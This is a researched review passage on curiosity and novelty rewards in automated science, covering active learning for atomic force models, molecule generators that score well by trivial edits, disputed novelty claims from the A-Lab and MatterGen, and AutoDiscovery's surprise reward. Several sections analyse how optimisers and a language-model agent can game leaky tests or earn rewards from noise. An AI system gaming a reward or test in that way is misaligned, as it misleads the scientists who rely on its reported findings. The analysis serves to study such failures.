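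Another restraint, available for some models, sets a lower and an upper limit on the extrapolation grade, which measures how far a structure lies outside the range of the training data. Chepkasov and colleagues explain that a grade above 1 means extrapolation and that a structure with a grade above about 10 is too extreme to trust even temporarily. In a simulation of lithium, raising the grade that triggered a new calculation from 1 to 11 cut the calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error hardly changed, though the largest error grew. Most of the structures that triggered a calculation at the stricter setting evidently added little.

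These limits help only if the uncertainty estimate is roughly right. Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, warn that models often underestimate their errors, so a simulation can reach unphysical structures before the estimate reaches the limit. They multiply the estimates by a factor chosen so that no more than 5 per cent of the errors in a calibration set exceed them. This guarantee covers only structures of the same kind as those in the calibration set, and a search for unfamiliar structures soon finds ones that differ from them. Still, calibration on as few as five structures was enough to flag unreliable predictions for a flexible porous crystal.

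With this safeguard, a biased simulation of alanine dipeptide at 300 K produced a model with an energy error of 0.002 eV per atom, less than a thirteenth of the error after unbiased runs at 300 or 600 K. Unbiased runs at 1,200 K did about as well, and adding the bias at that temperature did not improve the model. The bias was mainly useful because the researchers did not have to find a suitable temperature, which helps with molecules that would fall apart when heated.

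### Calculations that fail

Unphysical structures can also make the quantum calculation fail. A DFT program repeatedly refines its description of the electrons until the result stops changing. Zaverkin and colleagues report that this process often fails to converge for unphysical structures, which wastes computer time and leaves no result to train on. The models' predictions for that structure still disagree, so the program that selects structures may pick the same one or a close neighbour again unless it records the failure. One successful calculation would remove this uncertainty, but without it the uncertainty in practice persists as noise does.

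A calculation that converged to a wrong energy would be harder to catch. Repeating it with the same settings would normally give the same wrong answer, and the ensemble's predictions would come to agree on it. Zaverkin and colleagues describe only failures to converge, so this danger remains hypothetical.

### Why models need some bad structures

A structure with a true thermal weight of $10^{-17}$ may be common in a simulation with a bad model. Van der Oord and colleagues describe "holes", deep energy minima that exist only in the model because it has no training data there. Atoms that fall into a hole may never come out. If a structure's true energy is 1 eV above the minimum and the model underestimates it by 1 eV, the structure will be as likely as the stable one in the simulation.

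The remedy is to calculate a few structures inside the hole, so some unphysical structures are worth calculating. A thermal weight based on the predicted energy allows the search to select them, because the model wrongly predicts that they are stable. Once the model has been trained on their true energies from DFT, the weight excludes similar structures. The search can therefore correct the errors that would ruin a simulation without calculating every way a molecule can break.

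Discarding structures after the calculation has the opposite effect. In a study of alanine dipeptide, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues removed structures with extremely high energies, such as those above 200 kcal/mol (8.7 eV), because they interfered with training. The models still disagreed strongly in that region, and simulations that started there were unstable. The researchers argue that this may not matter, since no ordinary simulation would reach such energies. But the discarded calculations had already used computer time, and a search based on disagreement could keep returning to the region.

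A gentler option is to remove only the most extreme numbers, as van der Oord and colleagues did when they fitted a model for long polymer chains and left out individual force components above 20 eV/Å. Known physics can also replace some of the data. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) describes biased simulations of aluminium and silicon that use a standard formula for the short-range repulsion between atoms. This repulsion pushes atoms apart before they overlap, so the program need not learn it from examples. The bias strength in those runs was 0.15, below the level that had caused problems in polyethylene glycol.

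Too little exploration also does harm. Kang and colleagues checked 112 materials and found ten for which models trained in the ordinary way predicted rare events incorrectly. In copper iodide, defects form spontaneously and reduce the thermal conductivity by a factor of 3.5, but the model did not reproduce them. In silver gallium selenide, the model produced an event that doesn't happen in the real material. Average errors on test data revealed neither problem. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, about 300 to 330 further DFT calculations, chosen with the capped rule, corrected both.

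Large general-purpose potentials have a similar weakness. *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Data Sets* notes that they perform inconsistently away from equilibrium, probably because much of their training data came from structures relaxing toward an energy minimum. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the error in the energy barriers for moving atoms was 0.74 eV, about a hundred times the ordinary energy errors. Atoms must cross such barriers to react or diffuse. A restraint that admitted only structures near equilibrium would not correct this weakness.

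After training, the bias can be reversed to steer simulations away from structures on which the models disagree. Schran, Brezina and Marsalek (2020), in *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning*, add an energy penalty when disagreement passes a threshold, which stabilises the simulation by keeping it among structures well covered by the training data. During training, the same penalty would keep the simulation away from the structures from which the models could learn most.

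### Usefulness as a separate criterion

Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*, argue that many programs still choose data only by how informative it is likely to be. They recommend also checking that a structure is physically valid and represents the materials of interest. Chepkasov and colleagues mention at least one case in which random selection produced a better potential than active learning did.

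Searching for variety instead of disagreement doesn't remove the problem. Wang, Rao and Zhu (2026), in *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, selected 800 structures to be as different from one another as possible. On held-out data of the same kind, the energy error was 2.9 to 10.1 times lower than with random selection, depending on the material. But on a separate, hand-picked test set, the predicted forces and stresses for carbon were less accurate than with random selection. The researchers attribute this to their data containing too many distorted structures, while the test set emphasised structures close to equilibrium.

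In *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials*, Zou, Birks and colleagues (2026) use rules of motion that favour plausible structures. They simulate several copies of the system together. The copies spread out because they repel one another, but each is also pulled toward low-energy regions that the others have found. In the limit of infinitely many copies and infinitely small steps, thermal probabilities are a stable outcome of these rules. A real run has only a few copies, so it follows those probabilities only approximately.

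They tested the method on a silicon surface whose top atoms rearrange after the crystal splits. The table gives the error in the energy of this rearrangement after five rounds of up to 30 calculations. The true value, according to DFT, is −0.279 J/m².

| Method | Error (J/m²) |
|---|---|
| Repelling copies, with automatic choice of when to calculate | 0.025 |
| Repelling copies, with structures chosen afterwards | 0.036 |
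| Ordinary simulation at 700 K | 0.042 |
| Simulation at 700 K pushed towards uncertainty | 0.087 |
| Ordinary simulation at 300 K | 0.12 |

The uncertainty-driven simulation was the first to predict correctly that the rearranged surface is more stable, but it then overshot and ended with about twice the error of an ordinary simulation at the same temperature. The two simulations also differed in how they selected structures, so the bias may not be the only cause of the larger error. Zou and colleagues ran the uncertainty-driven method twice and the others three times, too few to rank the top three with confidence. On this surface, heating the atoms and choosing varied snapshots worked almost as well as the new method.

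## Compounds that counted as new

Compounds that programs propose often have to pass a novelty test. The simplest test looks up each compound in a database and counts it as new if it has no entry. The novelty scores for spectra measured a distance, which noise could inflate, but a lookup only checks for a match, so a compound that barely differs from a known one passes as easily as one unlike anything chemists have made.

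### One extra carbon atom

A molecule generator learns from a collection of known molecules and then writes others. Common benchmarks measure how many of its products are valid molecules, how many are distinct, how closely they resemble the training collection as a group, and how many are novel:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{\text{generated molecules absent from the training collection}}{\text{all generated molecules}}.$$

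Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, showed that these measures are easy to satisfy. Their AddCarbon procedure involves no learning and just inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule. According to Heidenreich's *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, this was enough for near-perfect scores on widely used benchmarks.

In the usual text notation, ethanol is CCO, and adding a carbon makes it CCCO, which is propanol. If the collection contains ethanol but not propanol, propanol counts as fully novel. One extra carbon hardly changes a molecule's weight or solubility, so the altered molecules still resemble the collection, and different starting molecules mostly give different results. The benchmarks reward molecules that are similar to the known ones but missing from the collection, and making near-copies is the easiest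 way to meet both criteria.

Propanol is a real compound, and many of AddCarbon's other products could probably exist too, but the high score isn't evidence that a generator has learned any chemistry.

### A wrong score or a gamed one

Renz and colleagues designed AddCarbon to expose a weak test and did not train it to maximise its score. They also studied programs that search for molecules a machine-learned model scores highly for a property such as biological activity. They checked the results with separate control models. The search produced molecules that scored well on the first model but poorly on the controls.

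*Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021) attributes the gap to problems with the predictive models themselves, even though the search appears to be exploiting the first model's mistakes. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose two models' scores are normally distributed across ordinary molecules, with a correlation of 0.6. Molecules that score 3 standard deviations above average on the first model will average only 1.8 on the second. Anyone who picked the top molecules from a printed list would see the same drop, without any search.

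If the search program's molecules also averaged 1.8 on the second model, the models would simply be unreliable. If they averaged 0.5, the search would be gaming the first model by finding molecules on which that model is unusually wrong. In general, a test is wrong if it fails on compounds that nobody optimised to pass it, and a system is gaming the test if optimisation makes the failures more common.

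### A curious molecule designer

Thiede, Krenn and colleagues (2020), in *Curiosity in exploring chemical space*, gave a molecule-designing agent a prediction-error reward. The agent writes a molecule one symbol at a time, up to 35 symbols, in a notation where every string stands for a valid molecule. A second network predicts the property $p$ that the chemist wants to maximise. In one version, the reward for a molecule $m$ is

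$$r(m) = p(m) + \alpha\,|\hat p(m)-p(m)|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the prediction and $\alpha$ sets the weight of curiosity, after the researchers have scaled both parts to a similar size. The network does not predict the next string, because that is just the current string plus the symbol the agent has chosen, and predicting it would teach the network no chemistry.

The agent had three tasks. The first was druglikeness, a measure of how well eight properties of a molecule match those of 771 approved oral drugs. The second was penalised logP, a score that rises with a molecule's preference for oil over water and its estimated ease of synthesis, and falls with the number of rings. The third was similarity to the drug celecoxib. All three scores come from formulas that give the same result for a given molecule every time, so there was no noise to attract the agent.

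For comparison, Thiede and colleagues tried a novelty score that rewards a molecule for differing from the agent's recent ones. The table gives the best value found, averaged over three runs, for the best-performing version of each method.

| Task | No curiosity | Prediction error | Unlike recent molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druglikeness | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.883 |
| Penalised logP | 9.580 | 10.364 | 9.580 |
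| Similarity to celecoxib | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.224 |

Prediction error performed best on every task, and the winning agents always had the largest curiosity weight tested. But the comparison somewhat favors curiosity, because the table shows the best of the 24 versions of the prediction-error reward that the researchers' listed options allow. An agent without curiosity has no such settings to vary. With three runs and no reported spread, the small gain in druglikeness could be luck.

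The best-known solution to the penalised logP task is a chain of sulfur atoms, which does not resemble a drug. At first, every agent got stuck on a carbon chain. When the researchers started each molecule with a sulfur atom, two agents, both curious, found the sulfur chain. Curiosity got them past a local optimum, as intended, but led them to a higher-scoring molecule that was worse as a drug. The chemist's target score failed under optimisation pressure, even though it included an estimate of how easy the molecule would be to make.

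The experiment doesn't show whether curiosity led to more unstable or unsynthesisable molecules. Thiede and colleagues didn't filter out either or count the unstable ones, and they warn that the structures from both kinds of agent "may look a bit strange to organic chemists". There is some reason to expect an effect, since a network is likely to make large errors on molecules unlike any it has seen, just as predictions from models of atomic forces differ most for broken structures.

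The novelty score in the last column would at least give AddCarbon little reward. It measures how similar two molecules are by dividing the number of small structural features they share by the number found in either. If adding a carbon leaves 36 of 44 features in common, the similarity is 0.82, so the reward is low. However, an impossible molecule could receive a high reward.

### How a target qualified at the A-Lab

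The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products with X-rays. Researchers gave it a list of compounds to make, and its learning algorithm chose recipes likely to raise the yield. Because it had no curiosity reward, it is an example of how a novelty test fails, but not of how an agent learns to seek out such failures.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the laboratory made 41 "novel compounds" from a list of 58 in 17 days. The researchers checked for novelty before the robots started. They took calculated crystals from the Materials Project database and kept those with no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of measured crystals. They then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in data extracted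 by software from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were stable in air, and the researchers had ready access to ingredients for 58 of those. They acknowledged that these checks were not exhaustive, but believed that 52 of the 58 had never been reported.

To identify a product, the A-Lab recorded its diffraction pattern, the set of angles at which the powder scatters X-rays strongly. A neural network compared the pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements, and it could identify only those structures. The researchers ran 100 variants of the network and took the most frequent answer.

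A second program then performed a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern $\hat y$ is as close as possible to the measured pattern $y$. The usual measure of misfit is

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i^2}},$$

where the weights $w_i$ reflect the precision of each reading. Szymanski and colleagues trained this program with a reward for lowering the misfit, using eight patterns from samples of a single compound. If the target made up more than half of the product, the laboratory stopped and recorded a success.

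A low misfit can't establish that a compound is new, because a known compound might fit just as well. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that a missing peak may add no more to the misfit than a slightly wrong peak shape, although the missing peak may be the only evidence that distinguishes the new compound from a known one.

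### Sites that two metals share

The main objection concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. If a crystal contains two similar metals, each may have its own sites (an ordered crystal), or they may share the same sites at random (a disordered one). The Materials Project describes only ordered crystals, because a standard quantum calculation needs a whole atom at each site. If two metals really mix at random, it therefore predicts an ordered crystal that no catalogue contains, even if the disordered one has been known for decades.

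In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the A-Lab's targets, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites. That order should produce an extra diffraction peak near 21.1°, but Leeman and colleagues found none. The pattern matched a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a long-studied material. The crystal's repeating unit was 4.203 Å wide, compared with 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. This implies that about 74 per cent of the metal was magnesium, close to the 75 per cent in the recipe.

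A rough calculation shows why a furnace favours disorder. Random mixing of the two metals lowers the free energy of Mg₃NiO₄ by

$$-kT\,(0.75\ln 0.75 + 0.25\ln 0.25) \approx 0.56\,kT$$

per metal atom. At 1,000°C, this comes to 0.031 eV per atom of the whole crystal. An ordered arrangement would have to be more stable than that before mixing to win. The database's stability calculations apply at absolute zero, where the mixing term vanishes, and the A-Lab's limit for a promising target was an energy within 0.010 eV per atom of stability.

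In other cases, the measurement could not have settled whether the product was ordered. For the target MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal order lies at 9.3°, and the A-Lab's scans began at 10°. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that order between them is very hard to detect. Both are in the target Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, which has the same composition as a disordered compound listed in the catalogue under half the formula, Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅. This target is one of five lead–antimony oxides among the A-Lab's products whose disordered forms chemists described in the 1980s. The five are related to Naples yellow, a pigment with variants that the ancient Egyptians used.

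### The counts on each side

Leeman and colleagues examined 43 products: the original 41, and two that formed only after people reground or reheated the samples. They focused on 36 in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample. In 24 of these, they found no evidence for the predicted order and a known disordered version of the compound. In 18 the fit was very poor, and in eight the researchers had fitted a different structure from the one predicted. Three were compounds already in the literature. (Many products had more than one of these problems.)

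| | Original paper | Leeman and colleagues | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41, or 43 with human help | 3 | 36, or 38 with human help |
| New to science | Most | None | No longer claimed |

The figure of three is best read as the number of syntheses that Leeman and colleagues accepted, rather than the number that took place. They had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs and do not present their own fits as definitive. For some products, they show that a known compound explains the pattern better than the target does. For others, they argue only that the pattern is not enough to distinguish the target from a known compound, which leaves the target possible but unproven. Even this is enough to reject a claim of discovery, because whoever makes the claim has to prove it.

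Chemists began to object on social media soon after the paper appeared (Helix, 2026). Gerbrand Ceder, one of the paper's senior authors, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses, according to Chemistry World. He also conceded that a person could do a better refinement, VentureBeat reported.

In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues wrote that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This explains only part of the original text, which also said that 52 of the targets had no known previous synthesis. The researchers dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They refitted the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the laboratory's remaining 40 successes, while four were inconclusive. They also changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

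The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The correction settles the dispute about novelty in the critics' favour, but the two sides still disagree about what counts as making a target. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) counts a partly disordered form of the target as a success. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

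### A crystal known since 1971

The same mistake occurred with a more advanced program. In January 2025, Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft presented MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures and can target chosen properties. They checked its proposals against a large reference set of known and calculated crystals. To demonstrate the model, they synthesized one of the proposed compounds that had passed as new, a hard oxide of tantalum and chromium (TaCr₂O₆), but the product was disordered.

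In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) identified MatterGen's proposed compound as a known type of crystal, first reported in 1971, in which tantalum and chromium share the same sites. The known compound was in MatterGen's reference set. The proposal looked different because its metals were ordered, which made the repeating unit three times as long. The two published structures also used different axes, so they matched only after a 90° rotation.

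Juelsholt calls the two compounds identical, which is too strong if composition counts, because the known compound has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium and the proposed one has twice as much chromium as tantalum. But Juelsholt's refit of the published X-ray data put tantalum at 43 per cent of the metal, closer to the known compound's 50 per cent than to the proposed compound's 33. Zeni and colleagues had obtained the proposed ratio with a model in which the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimate. Juelsholt acknowledges that the new figure may also be off, because the details of the instrument are missing.

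The product wasn't an improvement on the known compound either, with a resistance to compression of 169 GPa compared with 181 GPa. But one failure isn't enough to estimate MatterGen's error rate. The only repeats Juelsholt found among the model's other published proposals were some iron oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already described as likely ordered versions of disordered crystals.

### Many candidates and a leaky test

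There is no evidence of gaming in either case. Only the A-Lab's refinement program had learned from a reward, and exploiting that reward would probably have produced deceptively good fits, but Leeman and colleagues complained that the fits were bad. The novelty tests failed because they compared predictions of ordered crystals with records of disordered ones.

Even a small error rate in a novelty test can produce many false discoveries when a program makes many proposals. Imagine a generator that proposes 1,000 crystals, of which 20 are new and 980 repeat known materials in some form. If the test misses 5 per cent of the repeats, 49 of them pass along with the 20 new crystals, so 71 per cent of the apparent discoveries are false, even though nothing has optimised the proposals to exploit the test's errors.

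If the generator learned from which proposals passed, it would start to game the test by producing more ordered versions of disordered crystals, which pass easily and are almost inexhaustible. Two metals that share 16 sites equally can be arranged in 12,870 ways, although many are the same by symmetry, and changing the ratio of the metals gives even more variants. Like AddCarbon's extra atom, each change is trivial but produces something that no database lists. A curiosity reward based on such a test would encourage this gaming, so the A-Lab's error matters for curious systems even though the A-Lab was not one.

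### Testing novelty, stability and synthesis

A better novelty test would have to account for disorder. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reviews methods that turn the averages experimenters report into sets of fully specified structures for simulation. A test could also work in the opposite direction, by letting similar metals in a proposed crystal share sites and then searching the catalogue for the result. That search would probably have matched both Mg₃NiO₄ and TaCr₂O₆ to known compounds.

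Some disagreements about novelty have no technical solution. A mixture with an untried ratio of metals is new in a sense, but infinitely many such mixtures are possible. Juelsholt would count one as important only if nobody had considered that combination of elements or that region of compositions before, or if the exact ratio gave the material much better properties. Leeman and colleagues ask researchers to say in what respect a compound is new and to give evidence for that feature, such as evidence of atomic order if the order is what's new. They also want measurements of composition and a comparison with every known compound that might plausibly have formed instead.

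Tests of stability have their own errors. The standard test compares a compound's energy with that of the most stable mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition:

$$E_d = E_{\text{compound}} - E_{\text{best mixture}}.$$

A negative value means that the compound should not decompose at absolute zero. An error in the calculated energy of a competing compound can make a doubtful compound look stable. The A-Lab never made La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which the calculations favoured, and kept producing LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists make LaMnO₃ routinely, although its calculated energy was 0.12 eV per atom too high for it to be stable. A strict stability filter would also discard many real materials, since only about half of the compounds in the catalogue of measured crystals are stable by this kind of calculation.

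Passing the stability test doesn't guarantee that a compound can be made, either. The A-Lab's targets were all predicted to be stable or nearly stable, and Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relation between $E_d$ and success among them. Machine-learning models that predict synthesis directly lack reliable negative examples, because a failed attempt rarely proves that a compound can't be made. Only 30 per cent of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target, and people later reground the powder or raised the temperature to make two targets that the lab had missed. One of the two was Mg₃NiO₄, which is a success only if the disordered form counts.

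## Language-model agents rewarded for surprising hypotheses

AutoDiscovery, a program from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compares each finding with what a language model expected, whereas a database lookup can only show whether somebody has recorded the finding before. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) give the program a dataset but no research question. The language model proposes an experiment, which is always an analysis of existing data, and a hypothesis about its outcome. It then writes Python code to run the test and interprets the output. The program earns a reward if the result changes the model's belief in the hypothesis.

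Majumder and Agarwal (2025), in *AutoDS*, justify rewarding surprising hypotheses by citing research that found improbable hypotheses often had more scientific impact. That research studied published work, which had already passed some scrutiny, so its findings may not apply to hypotheses a program has just generated.

### How answers become a reward

Before the test, AutoDiscovery asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. The answers can differ because the model generates text partly at random. After the test, the program shows the model the results and asks another 30 times. If $k$ of the first 30 answers and $k'$ of the second 30 are "true", the estimated beliefs are

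$$P_{\text{before}} = \text{Beta}(1+k,\;31-k), \qquad P_{\text{after}} = \text{Beta}(1+k+k',\;61-k-k').$$

A Beta distribution spreads belief over the possible values of a probability $\theta$, here the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The means are $(1+k)/32$ and $(1+k+k')/62$. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{after}}\,\|\,P_{\text{before}})=\int_0^1 P_{\text{after}}(\theta)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\theta)}{P_{\text{before}}(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

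In the original version, the search used only part of this information. A hypothesis received a reward of 1 if the mean reached or crossed 0.5 from either side, and 0 otherwise. For example, with 6 "true" answers before the test and 28 after it, the mean rises from 0.22 to 0.56, so the reward is 1. If the mean rises from 0.56 to 0.77, the reward is 0 because the mean was already above 0.5.

The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one grows out of the results on its branch. To choose a branch, the program calculates

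$$\text{UCT}(H)=\frac{\sum_{h} S(h)}{N(H)}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}},$$

where $S(h)$ is the reward for hypothesis $h$, the sum covers $H$ and everything that grew from it, $N(H)$ is the number of visits to that part of the tree, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the program has neglected.

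Agarwal and colleagues tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance. With GPT-4o as the language model, tree search found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than simpler searches, and it did best on 17 of them. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, a greedy search that always extended the best branch did as well as tree search. These comparisons count a result as surprising when it changes the language model's own belief, so a search that produced more false surprises would also have scored higher.

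The human study is more independent. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject judged more than 500 hypotheses in an online survey, and 67 per cent of AutoDiscovery's surprising findings surprised them too. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for answering that a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11 per cent. Measuring a change in the model's belief therefore matched human surprise much better than asking for its opinion. However, the survey didn't test whether the findings were correct, and false ones could score well because people who know a subject should disagree with them.

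### What an ideal observer would discount

As with information gain, pure noise produces little reward when the observer is an ideal Bayesian, who knows how reliable each test is and updates beliefs exactly. After a few tests of a column of random numbers, this observer expects the column to be unrelated to anything else, and further tests hardly change that belief.

Chance can still make a false hypothesis look true. Suppose a program tests 1,000 hypotheses, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is false and an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) if it is true.

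| | 10% of hypotheses true | 2% of hypotheses true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 100 | 20 |
| True positives | 80 | 16 |
| False positives | 45 | 49 |
| Share of positives that are false | 36% | 75% |

If the model's probability estimates are at all informative, the hypotheses it rates as unlikely are true less often than the rest. Rewarding positive results for those hypotheses moves the search towards the right-hand column.

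An ideal observer would allow for this. If $\pi$ is the belief before the test, the belief after a positive result is

$$\frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

A positive result on this test raises an observer's belief in a hypothesis from 10 per cent to 64 per cent, which earns AutoDiscovery's reward. If the observer starts at 2 per cent, the same result raises belief to only 25 per cent and earns nothing. A positive result can earn the reward only if the observer gave the hypothesis at least a 6 per cent chance beforehand.

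If the model answers "false" 30 times before seeing a significant result and "true" 30 times afterward, AutoDiscovery's update raises the mean belief from 0.03 to exactly 0.5, which is enough for the reward. An ideal observer with the same starting belief would reach only 0.34. The original formula always gives the second set of answers the weight of 30 observations, whether the experiment used 20 rows of data or 20,000.

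Agents also earn the reward for surprising negative results, where the model expected the data to support a hypothesis and they did not. Agarwal and colleagues found that these were more common than surprises in the other direction. A negative result can be wrong because the test was too weak to detect a real effect. If 900 of 1,000 plausible hypotheses are true, a test with 80 per cent power misses 180 of them and correctly rejects 95 of the 100 false ones, so 65 per cent of the negative results are wrong. At 50 per cent power, the share rises to 83 per cent.

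This is another way noise can lead to rewards. Random errors in a column make real relationships harder to detect, as does testing them on a small part of the data. The model's instructions encourage it to study subsets, which can reveal real differences between groups but can also make a well-known effect seem to disappear. Nobody has measured how many of AutoDiscovery's negative surprises arise this way.

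### Errors that keep earning rewards

Even an ideal observer needs to know when the equipment is faulty, and here the equipment is a program that a language model has just written. If a survey records missing incomes as −9 and the program reads −9 as a real income, groups that often skip the question will look unexpectedly poor. The mistake affects every later hypothesis about income, so the branch can keep producing surprises, and tree search will extend it. Repeating the analysis with the same code doesn't help, because the code misreads the data in the same way each time.

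Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and found that about 98 per cent of the programs faithfully carried out their plans. But one program in their appendix, included as an example of a calculation that ran out of time, was meant to estimate which factors influence body-mass index and listed body-mass index itself as a factor. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the model sometimes invents attributes that are not in the dataset, even when instructed not to.

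A better language model should make fewer such mistakes, but it can't remove chance patterns from the data. AutoDiscovery may find such a pattern, propose a more detailed version of it and test that version on the same rows. The second result then looks like support for the first, although both come from the same chance pattern.

The model's answers are also noisy, so for this reward the closest thing to a noisy television is an inconclusive experiment. If the model is completely undecided about a hypothesis and the experiment is inconclusive, all 60 answers are coin tosses. The original rule would still record a surprise about 35 per cent of the time, because random variation often moves the mean to 0.5 or across it.

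In February 2026, the researchers changed the reward so that it grows with the size of the shift. In the coin-toss example, the typical shift in the mean is only about 0.06, so it would now earn little reward. They had also concluded that yes-or-no sampling exaggerates moderate beliefs, so they replaced the yes-or-no question with five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The model could also decline to comment. One likely cause of the exaggeration is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The temperature they used, 0.7, raises a 75 per cent probability of answering "true" to about 83 per cent.

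Another of their tests supports keeping the explicit Bayesian formula. The model's initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96, but after it was given 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had started with no prior belief. The formula gave 0.74. So the formula keeps weak evidence from overturning well-founded beliefs, although it can still give a fluke too much weight.

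### Controlling false discoveries

The AutoDiscovery paper describes no correction for the number of hypotheses tested and no held-out data for confirming the results. In later announcements, Ai2 says the program favours findings that are reproducible across analyses, but neither the original reward nor the February revision contains a term for reproducibility. According to an update to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), researchers had used the program to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May. If nine tenths of them were false and the program tested each at the 5 per cent level, about 2,000 false hypotheses would have come out positive by chance.

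An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that this is a practical concern. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for patterns in the behaviour of other generative models. Without error control, between 40 and 95 per cent of the reported patterns were false on average, depending on the method. The searches used neither AutoDiscovery's reward nor laboratory data, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often AutoDiscovery's patterns are false.

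Madras and colleagues then spent half of each search's budget on testing the proposed patterns with new outputs. They converted each p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no effect, into an evidence score $E=\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The procedure sorts the scores from largest to smallest and accepts the first $k$ hypotheses, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

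$$\frac{k\,E_{(k)}}{K}\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Here $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest score, $K$ is the maximum number of hypotheses and $\alpha$ is the false share that the researcher will tolerate on average. With $\kappa=0.5$, $K=500$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a lone discovery needs a p-value of $10^{-8}$, but a hundred hypotheses can pass together at $10^{-4}$. (The researchers mostly used a somewhat less strict version.)

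This reduced the share of false discoveries to about the 10 per cent target, but it also removed 36 per cent of the true ones. A second method, which adjusts to the number of hypotheses actually tested, recovered some of the lost discoveries. It also limits the information the search receives about earlier results to broad categories of evidence, so that small fluctuations can't guide it.

The approach is harder to apply to a fixed dataset. A generative model can produce new outputs on demand, but a survey has a fixed number of respondents. AutoDiscovery would have to set some rows aside before the search began, which would reduce the power of both the search and the final test. A second dataset avoids this problem. In the example where 2 per cent of hypotheses are true, repeating the 65 positive tests on independent data would leave about 13 true findings and 2 or 3 false ones, so the share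 of false findings would fall from 75 to 16 per cent.

### The breast cancer signal

AutoDiscovery's best-known finding has passed a test of this kind. On 27 August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that researchers at Providence, a hospital group, had confirmed a signal the program had found in breast cancer data. *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, by Majumder, Linak and colleagues, had used records of 1,097 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied public dataset.

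The first run tested 100 hypotheses without expert guidance. The model's belief in 27 of them rose, but the researchers judged none to be clinically useful. A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short comments on the results. The program used these comments in a second run of 500 hypotheses, and the model's belief in 13 of them rose by more than 0.2.

One of the 13 concerned invasive lobular carcinoma, which accounts for about 15 per cent of breast cancers in the United States. Doctors had thought these tumours provoked little immune response, and several immunotherapy trials had excluded them. AutoDiscovery found that two genes, PDCD1 and CD274, were more active in lobular tumours than in the more common ductal ones. Some immunotherapies block the proteins these genes encode.

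Majumder and colleagues tested the finding in a European dataset, using 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours of the most common subtype. Both genes differed in the expected direction, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.032, but the differences were small, with medians of 5.54 and 5.48 for PDCD1. A strict correction for testing two genes would put both p-values slightly above 0.05, but is probably too strict for genes with related functions. In the laboratory, they also found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in healthy breast tissue, but this can't show that lobular tumours contain more of them than ductal tumours do.

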